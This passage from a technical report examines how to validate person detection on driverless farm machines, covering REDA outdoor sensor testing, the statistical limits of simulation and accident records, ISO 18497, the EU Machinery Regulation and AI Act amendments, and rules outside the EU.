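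Each sensor has a specified detection area in which it should report any object. Every six milliseconds, the test stand stored the positions of the sensor and the dummy, and whether the sensor reported something. Plotted on a map, the points with a detection form the Real Environment Detection Area (REDA), the area the sensor actually covered in that weather. If the REDA is smaller than the specified area, the sensor misses the dummy in some places. If it is larger, the sensor reports objects outside the specified area. A fence around the stand kept everyone else out, so any other detection had to be a disturbance.

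A run started every three hours, day and night, with extra runs when the weather station registered rain or fog. Each run covered three scenarios, and over 250 days the stand collected more than 6,000 measurements for each of 15 sensor systems, including stereo cameras, laser scanners, radar and ultrasound.

Meltebrink and colleagues illustrate the method mainly with one laser scanner. In fog with visibility below 200 metres, its REDA grew well beyond the specified area because the scanner also reacted to the fog, which can cause false alarms. They also overlaid the areas from five types of weather to find the part the scanner covered in all of them. Fog reduced this part the most, so it can also cause gaps in coverage.

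The shape of the area matters too. A radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 square metres in the examples, but the radar's area was broken into pieces. The team distinguishes such cases by compactness:

compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²

On a scale where a circle scores 1, the stereo camera scored 0.82 and the radar 0.16. Someone who compared only the areas would have rated the two sensors equal.

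*Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* adds three scores that a machine maker can read at a glance. It first shifts the edge of the specified area to allow for the sensor's known delay. At 25 km/h, a sensor that needs one second to respond reports the dummy 6.94 metres late, even if nothing disturbs it. The evaluation also leaves out points close to the edge, where nobody can say for certain whether part of the dummy was already inside. The remaining points give:

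| Score | Calculation | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Detections inside the area / all points inside | Missed detections |
| Availability | Points outside without a detection / all points outside | False alarms |
| Usability | Correct points / all points | Either error |

In an invented example, the scores are 84.44% for reliability, 90.96% for availability and 88.67% for usability. The usability score depends on the mix of cases, as the accuracy of a runtime monitor does, so a sensor can score higher just because the dummy spent more time outside the area.

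A sensor's reliability score can differ from the share of people it detects. Suppose a dummy crosses 5 metres of the monitored area 100 times. One sensor always detects it 25 centimetres late, and another detects it at once on 95 crossings but never on the other five. Both have a reliability of 95%. Makers could allow for the first sensor's delay by enlarging the area slightly, but the second sensor would let the tractor run over five people. REDA data show the first detection after each entry, so makers can use them to tell the two sensors apart. For an acceptance test, makers should count the entries without a timely detection.

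The number of data points can overstate the amount of evidence. One measurement can contain 25,000 points, all from one dummy in one spell of weather. Even 6,000 measurements come from only 250 days, and if there was fog on five of those days, they provide little evidence about fog. The sensors also moved at no more than 2 metres a second (7.2 km/h), because the method was first used for an autonomous feed mixer. That is well below the speed of many tractors in the field.

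REDA still has a practical advantage over climate chambers. The French protocol tests robots in a chamber that produces fog or rain, and includes a run without an obstacle to check whether the weather alone triggers an alarm. A chamber can repeat the same fog for every robot, but Meltebrink and colleagues argue that it cannot realistically reproduce combinations of conditions, such as fog with dew on the lens after a cold night. These combinations occur naturally at the outdoor stand, although testers have to wait for them.

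Neither method determines what score is good enough. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* leaves the required score for each level of safety performance to future standards.

### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulators can generate millions of encounters, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a small child running in front of the implement. They can also show the same scene with and without dust, so any difference in the result must come from the dust. This makes simulation good at finding weaknesses. If the network fails to detect kneeling people at a certain sun angle in a simulator, engineers can then test that angle in a field.

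An intermediate option is to add artificial dust, fog or rain to real images or to the air in front of a real sensor. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* mentions a measure for such tests, the minimum object-detectable transmittance, which is the smallest fraction of light that must get through the fog or dust for the sensor to detect the object. A sensor that needs 30% of the light can detect the object up to 12 metres away in an even cloud with a β of 0.1 per metre, according to the formula for dust given earlier.

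It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to a real field, as the contrast between Pettersen and Zhu's results and the Bavarian dust trials suggested. Artificial raindrops may have the wrong edges, and simulated wheat may lack the gaps through which a person's sleeve would be visible to a camera.

The uncertainty can be expressed in a formula. Give each real encounter a simulated twin with the same person, position and weather. A real miss can occur either where the simulation also predicts a miss or where it wrongly predicts a detection, so:

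*P*(real miss) ≤ *P*(simulated miss) + *P*(simulated detection, real miss)

A million simulated encounters without a miss make the first term tiny but give no information about the second. The makers can measure the second term only by staging real encounters and comparing each with its simulated twin. If they stage 300 and find no disagreement of this kind, the bound on the second term is 3/300, or 1%. To lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 real encounters, as many as they would have needed without the simulator.

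Makers can avoid this problem only by adding assumptions, for example that a network which detects a person through thick fog will also detect them through thin fog. Real trials can test such an assumption in a few conditions, and the simulator can cover the rest. The safety argument then depends on how well the makers can defend the assumption, even if they report millions of simulated runs.

### Finding the unknown after release

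No test before release will include every combination of posture, clothing, crop and weather. Makers can estimate how much is still missing from the number of surprises they have had lately. Suppose they sort all the encounters they have recorded into types, such as "kneeling, stubble, low sun". A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, puts the probability that the next encounter belongs to a new type at:

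*P*(new type) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

Here *N* is the number of encounters and *N*₁ the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If 40 types have occurred once in 2,000 encounters, about one encounter in 50 will be of a new type. Most new types will be harmless. But if one encounter in ten is still of a new type, a maker who claims to have found nearly every type is plainly wrong. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the encounters, and it can't account for factors they never recorded.

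After release, the fleet is exposed to far more situations than any test team. A weakness that shows up once in 100,000 hours would appear about twice a year among the 500 tractors in the example, but a start-up with ten tractors would wait 25 years on average to see it. Makers therefore have a good reason to share what they find.

Missed detections are hard to notice because a tractor that misses a person records nothing unusual. Reviewing randomly chosen images would not help much, because with one ten-second encounter every 200 hours, only one image in 72,000 shows a person in the path. The makers need a signal that does not come from the camera's own detector. A thermal camera or radar could mark moments when it registers something warm or solid that the camera did not report, and the tractor could save the images from around those moments. Farm staff could also carry transmitters, so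 that software could check afterwards whether the tractor detected them when they came near, but strangers and children wouldn't have transmitters.

This kind of monitoring discovers hazards by exposing people to them, so it cannot justify releasing a machine whose known risks are still too high. A cautious maker would start with fenced fields, low speeds and a person watching nearby, and could then extend the operating conditions as encounters accumulate.

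### What an accident record could prove

Sensor performance on a test stand does not show how many people driverless field machines have injured or narrowly missed per hour of work. AI-TEST-FIELD and REDA measured detection on prepared sites, and John Deere's claims, discussed earlier, do not include a miss rate. None of these sources gives a rate of harm that a maker or regulator could compare with an acceptance criterion.

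A short record without accidents would also be weak evidence of safety. If the 500 tractors work for a year without hitting anyone, the formula 3/*n* gives an upper bound of one collision per 67,000 hours, about 15 times the tolerable rate. The fleet would have to work for 15 years without a collision to support the claim of one per million hours. Recording every encounter with a person would provide evidence sooner. At one encounter per 200 hours, the fleet would have 3,000 encounters in three years, and a missed detection counts even if the person steps aside.

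Unreported accidents weaken the evidence further. If only half of all collisions are reported, the bound doubles. The news is more likely to cover a death than a tractor that stopped 40 centimetres from someone's legs, although both may have the same cause. Accident statistics don't help if they record only that a moving tractor struck someone, because they don't distinguish a driverless machine from one whose driver was looking the wrong way.

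A useful record would include the hours worked as well as the accidents and near misses. For each event, investigators would need to know the speed, light, dust, crop, implement, the person's posture and the software version. They would also need the images from the last few seconds, and to know whether the runtime monitor accepted them and whether anyone had bypassed the safeguard. Without the images, an investigator may find that the camera, computer and brakes all worked and blame the person in the field.

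## What do standards and law require, and do they cover this kind of hazard?

The international standard for driverless farm machines and European machinery law both cover cases where a working camera misses a person, but neither sets a maximum miss rate. A maker who calculates that a tractor may miss at most 1 person in 1,000 therefore has no official figure to compare that limit with.

Standards are usually voluntary for makers, but the law binds anyone who sells the machine. The European Union links the two through harmonised standards. If a maker follows one that the EU has listed under a law, authorities presume the machine meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

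### The four parts of ISO 18497

ISO published the current ISO 18497 series in July 2024 to replace a single standard from 2018.

| Part | Subject | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine design principles and vocabulary | Starting, changing modes, alarms, monitoring and the response to faults |
| 2 | Obstacle protection | Detecting people and obstacles |
| 3 | Autonomous operating zones | Keeping the machine inside its working area |
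| 4 | Verification and validation | Testing, including the obstacle that represents a seated person |

Part 2 matters most for the tractor in the evening sun. It applies when a maker's risk assessment identifies a significant hazard and the maker relies on obstacle protection to reduce it. ISO then requires the maker to prevent the system from failing to detect a person or obstacle, detecting it late, misclassifying it or locating it wrongly.

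ISO lists 18 typical reasons for a missed or late detection. A few involve electrical problems, such as an erratic power supply, but most can occur when every part works. These include direct sunlight, dust, crops that hide a person, and clothing the same colour as the background. ISO also lists reasons for misclassification, including a model that interprets the scene inadequately because of its training or validation. In SOTIF terms, these are triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies.

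The requirement to prevent such errors cannot be taken literally, because ISO acknowledges that no sensing technology works perfectly in all conditions, machine geometries or applications. ISO wants both maker and operator to know the limits, but the maker still has to decide how many misses are acceptable. Part 2's annex on obstacle detection performance is informative, which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

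Part 2 requires the maker to restrict adjustments that would take the obstacle protection outside its defined operational limits. A farmer who gets too many false alarms from dust could then choose between settings the maker has approved, but could not make the detection less sensitive than those limits allow.

Part 2 also makes the content of other standards part of its requirements by listing them as normative references. These include ISO 12100 on risk assessment, and ISO 13849 and ISO 25119 on safety-related control systems. ISO 21448 is not among them, so a maker can comply with part 2 without doing a SOTIF analysis.

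### What a performance level measures

ISO 25119 covers farm machinery and takes much the same approach as ISO 13849, which covers machinery in general. Both grade safety functions by performance level, from *a* (lowest) to *e* (highest). Engineers choose the required level based on much the same three factors as in cars: severity, exposure and the chance of avoiding harm.

They then show that the design reaches this level by considering whether a second channel can take over if the first fails, how long components last before a dangerous failure, and what share of such failures the system's self-checks detect. They must also guard against a single cause disabling both channels and follow set procedures for developing software. ISO 13849 links each level to a rate of dangerous failures.

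| Performance level | Dangerous failures no more often than |
|---|---|
| *a* | One in 10,000 hours |
| *b* | One in 100,000 hours |
| *c* | One in about 330,000 hours |
| *d* | One in 1 million hours |
| *e* | One in 10 million hours |

These figures cover failures of the control system and exclude the errors of a network that is running as built. Suppose a camera system reaches level *d*, and someone is in the tractor's path once every 200 hours, as in the earlier example of an ordinary field. If the network misses 1% of people, it misses someone once every 20,000 hours on average, at least 50 times as often as the control system fails dangerously.

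The gap in actual risk may be even larger, because a hardware failure harms someone only if a person enters the machine's path before anybody notices the failure. If the system or a daily check reveals the failure within ten working hours, a person enters the path before then in about one failure in 20.

Raising the system from level *d* to level *e* would hardly help. If the hardware fails dangerously once every 2 million hours, failures and misses together occur 50.5 times per million hours. If better hardware fails only once every 20 million hours, the total falls to 50.05. The makers have to improve detection to reduce it substantially.

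The software rules in ISO 25119 don't close this gap either. Inspectors can check that programmers specified, wrote and tested the code properly, but flawless code can still run a network that never learned to recognise someone lying down. A second processor that repeats the calculation won't catch the error, because it will give the same wrong answer.

ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have started to deal with AI in functional safety. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI technologies by whether engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to them fully, only with additional methods, or not at all. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. A planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to provide requirements, guidance and worked examples in three parts, all still drafts in 2025.

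### Whether general principles are enough

ISO says it worded its series broadly because farm machinery varies so much. A small weeding robot and a combine harvester pose different dangers, and one machine may work with different implements. ISO argues that nobody could accurately set requirements for all of them from their type and mode of automation alone, so it also chose not to use the six automation levels used for cars.

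The series sets out principles for committees that write type-C standards, which contain detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. A type-C standard for driverless tillage tractors could, for example, specify a detection distance in dust and a test with a person lying on bare soil. Where a type-C standard differs from the series, the type-C standard takes precedence. This division of work is sensible, but if a machine has no type-C standard, its maker has to work out the details alone.

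Happich and colleagues report that a workshop held in early 2024 by the German machinery association VDMA and the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation found the specifications in ISO 18497 insufficient for bringing autonomous farm machines to market safely. The two organisations set up a working group to develop better tests of human detection, covering the sensors, software and safety functions together. The group aims to produce at least an ISO technical specification. The workshop took place before ISO published the 2024 series, so its criticism may not apply to every detail of the final text.

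German occupational safety bodies reached a similar view after the series came out. KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (late 2025) reports that they still considered the documents unsatisfactory. This position came out of a meeting of employers, employees, government and accident insurers. The participants see advantages in driverless machines, partly because climbing on and off causes at least half of all accidents with manually operated farm machinery. Their main demand is that the machines reliably detect anyone who may walk into an open field, including children.

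A network could detect the seated test obstacle in part 4 of ISO 18497 every time and still miss a child lying in stubble, so that obstacle alone is not an adequate test. KAN's dummies would add other postures and everyday clothing. Makers also cannot rely on current assistance systems, which KAN considers inadequate. European machinery law does not treat these optional aids as protective devices, because they support an operator who remains responsible for watching the surroundings.

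KAN requires machines to detect people "sufficiently reliably" but gives no number. It deliberately left the technical details to standards committees and discussions with makers. ISO likewise expects committees to set out the details in type-C standards, so the number needed depends on work that is still to be done. The VDMA's working group is one possible source.

Some engineers already add a SOTIF analysis voluntarily. In *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF Analysis for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025) first analyse possible faults using ISO 19014, a standard for earth-moving machinery, and IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. They then adapt ISO 21448 to examine perception and human misuse, because off-highway vehicles have no SOTIF standard of their own. They trace how a hazardous event could develop, derive tests from the steps, and compare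 the calculated probability of harm with a risk criterion.

For the tractor, this would add a step that ISO 18497 leaves open, judging whether the collision risk from a trigger such as low sun meets an acceptance criterion. But the manufacturer chooses the criterion and doesn't need outside approval for it, so a lenient criterion could make an unsafe tractor look well tested.

The critics therefore have the stronger case on what ISO 18497 achieves today. Its principles cover the hazard, and ISO 12100 requires makers to assess hazards whether or not a fault causes them. But two makers could follow the same principles and accept miss rates that differ a hundredfold, and a buyer could not use the standard to tell which machine had the lower rate.

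### What the EU Machinery Regulation demands

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Some publications give 14 January, the date in the original text, which the EU later corrected. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transition period in which makers can choose between the two laws. Machines placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 must comply with the Directive, and dealers may still sell them afterwards.

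The EU Regulation covers hazards that arise without a fault, although it does not use the term SOTIF. It defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", whatever its cause. The maker must assess the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so this duty covers a tractor that drives towards a person because the sun dazzles its camera.

Under the Regulation, makers must also first eliminate hazards or minimise risks through design, then add protective measures for the risks that remain, and finally warn users about any residual risk. A warning in the manual against driving into low sun is therefore no substitute for software that prevents it, if such software is feasible. KAN likewise gives technical measures precedence over organisational ones.

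These requirements are mandatory, but where the state of the art does not allow makers to meet an objective, the EU requires them to come as close as possible. This clause is reasonable for a technology that cannot be perfect, but it makes the limit hard to define. If no camera can detect a brown coat in dense dust, a maker might argue that missing it is unavoidable. An inspector could reply that a tractor can stop in dense dust, so the state of the art does allow a safe solution.

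For the first time, European machinery law also includes a category for autonomous mobile machinery. Piovaccari and colleagues describe this as machinery that can ensure all its essential safety functions within its travel and working area without permanent interaction with an operator. *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, from CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, summarises the main duty as travelling safely in a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. A maker could therefore sell a robot that relies on a fence around the field, but a robot in an open field beside a footpath needs to detect people.

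Annex III of the Regulation allows remote supervisors to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but only when they can see its movement and working area directly or through a camera. Makers must also avoid tasks that require long periods of concentrated monitoring. This makes it difficult to justify a design in which one person has to watch screens all night for a pedestrian the machine has failed to detect.

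CEMA adds that manufacturers must store data whenever safety software makes a decision. This could help investigators, but only if the record also includes decisions to keep driving, because the machine won't stop for a person it fails to detect.

### The exclusion of tractors

Many driverless tractors may fall outside these rules because the European Union excludes agricultural tractors covered by Regulation 167/2013, the law on approving tractors, along with the systems and components built for them. The exclusion does not apply to machinery mounted on a tractor. Piovaccari and colleagues note that the tractor law does not address autonomous vehicles.

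A purpose-built weeding robot or a self-propelled harvester would therefore normally come under the new duties, while a conventional tractor with a camera kit might not. The Machinery Regulation does cover implements that the farmer attaches, such as cultivators, as interchangeable equipment. The same camera, used to protect people in front of the machine, could then fall under different laws on two similar machines.

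This legal division fits the danger poorly, because someone kneeling between the tractor and the cultivator is at risk from both. KAN wants manufacturers to assess the two together. It bases its definition of driverless farm machinery on the Machinery Regulation, but that does not settle whether the Regulation covers a particular tractor.

### Whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving

For most machines, manufacturers can assess compliance themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an outside body must do so for six higher-risk categories. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in. For such machinery, the outside body assesses only the built-in learning system.

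Developers normally fix the parameters of a tractor's neural network before the tractor is sold, so the network stops learning. Someone outside the manufacturer has to examine the network only if it still counts as self-evolving.

The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the rule covers most components based on machine learning, including pre-trained classifiers. Its reasoning is that the network evolved during training and the results show up when the machine operates. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* describes the test as whether a system can respond flexibly to new inputs, regardless of when it learned to do so. Intertek sells certification services and would gain from a broad rule. Piovaccari and colleagues also place autonomous machines with machine-learning safety systems in the higher-risk group, but they don't discuss frozen networks separately.

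The wording of the Regulation, however, suggests that a network frozen before sale is not self-evolving. If every trained network were self-evolving, the EU could have written "using machine learning approaches" and left out "self-evolving". Annex III also requires makers to consider hazards that could arise from an "intended evolution" during the machine's life, which suggests behaviour that changes after the sale. A frozen network responds to new images, but so does a rule that counts white pixels, which would not normally be called self-evolving.

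The purpose of the list supports Intertek's reading. One reason for requiring an outside assessment is uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies. Freezing a network neither removes this uncertainty nor makes people in the tractor's path safer, because its learned parameters remain just as hard to inspect and its errors just as hard to predict.

A maker might collect images all season, retrain the network and send the update to every tractor in spring. The fleet's behaviour would then change every year, although engineers make the change and the network does not alter itself. The Regulation has a separate term, "substantial modification", for certain safety-relevant changes after the sale, but only if the maker did not foresee or plan them. A scheduled update would not fit that definition, even if the new network is worse at detecting people lying down.

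Under the narrower reading, the legal requirements depend on who supplies the camera system. Protective devices that detect people are on a second list, and a maker who sells one separately can avoid an outside assessment only by following suitable harmonised standards. Happich and colleagues say the harmonised sensor standard, IEC 61496, mainly covers indoor and industrial uses. They consider IEC TS 62998 more useful for farms because it addresses outdoor conditions. A tractor maker that builds the detection into its own machine does not sell a separate device, so it might be able to assess the same technology itself.

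The wording supports the narrower reading better, but a cautious maker would still plan for an outside assessment. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the European Commission has released draft chapters of its guide to the Regulation and that their content may still change. The *Joint industry position* asked the Commission to postpone the assessment rules for the two machine-learning categories by at least 24 months, but the dates in the Regulation have not changed.

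### How the 2026 amendment treats machinery

A person detector in a machine could also come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. To avoid duplicate rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The change took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's rules cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after the sale and reporting of serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says that the EU is reorganising these duties, not dropping them, but that the effect will depend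 on what the Commission writes.

The AI Act's data rules could matter most for the tractor. They require training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the Commission carries this requirement over, an inspector could ask why a dataset for open fields contains hardly any children or people lying down. But a dataset can represent ordinary farm work and still contain too few people lying down, so the Commission would also have to refer to the hazards.

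The machinery requirements will apply only to AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside assessment under the relevant product law. Under the narrower reading of "self-evolving", a frozen detector built into a harvester might therefore not need the outside assessment or have to meet the new AI requirements.

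How a maker describes the system also affects which rules apply. The European Union now says a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to assist the user do not qualify. A maker could describe a camera as an assistance system to avoid the stricter rules, but would then need some other protective measure before letting the machine work without a driver.

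From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, which could take more than 18 months, makers have to work with the general safety requirements. They may also use harmonised standards for the AI Act to show that their AI systems comply. The AI Act also applies indirectly to tractors outside the Machinery Regulation, because the Commission has to consider the Act's requirements when it writes future rules for AI safety components in tractors.

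### The legal status of ISO 18497

The European edition of ISO 18497-2 appeared in August 2024, but the standards bodies wrote it to support the old Directive. An annex lists which of the Directive's requirements the standard covers. ISO explains there that makers gain a presumption of conformity only once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal under the Directive. The edition has no such list for the new Regulation, so following it does not by itself give makers that presumption from January 2027. In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation.

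Even a citation would cover only part of the problem. The annex links obstacle detection to the Directive's requirement for safe and reliable control systems. But it marks both the special requirements for protective devices and the risks from variations in operating conditions as "not covered". Other parts of the series or other standards may cover some of these points. A certificate of compliance with part 2 alone would not show that a tractor meets the law when it drives from clear air into dust.

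### Rules outside the European Union

California's workplace safety rules for farm equipment require an operator at the controls of moving self-propelled machines, with narrow exceptions such as slow machines that follow a furrow. In 2022, the state's standards board rejected a petition by the tractor maker Monarch to allow driverless operation. Requiring a driver means regulators don't have to decide how good the camera must be, although a tired driver looking into the evening sun can also miss someone.

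Japan permits driverless work under supervision, and its agriculture ministry has issued safety guidelines since 2017. The national test protocols described by Piovaccari and colleagues assume that an operator watches from in or near the field. For tractors, the tests include person and obstacle detection, but testing whether the machine detects someone before it sets off is optional. For rice transplanters, person detection is optional altogether, and the main test checks that the machine does not leave the paddy field. Both programmes could therefore leave untested whether a machine detects a person standing beside a wheel or implement at start-up.

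Australia's general workplace safety law has no comparable requirement for a driver on the machine. It requires businesses to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable. In 2021, grain growers and machinery makers published a voluntary code of practice for field machines with autonomous functions.

Britain also combines general duties with voluntary guidance. Its 2008 machinery regulations are based on the old EU Directive, while the new EU Regulation will apply in Northern Ireland. In 2023, the British Standards Institution published BS 8646, a code of practice for using autonomous machines in farming and horticulture. Farmers can use it to plan the work and keep people away from the machine.
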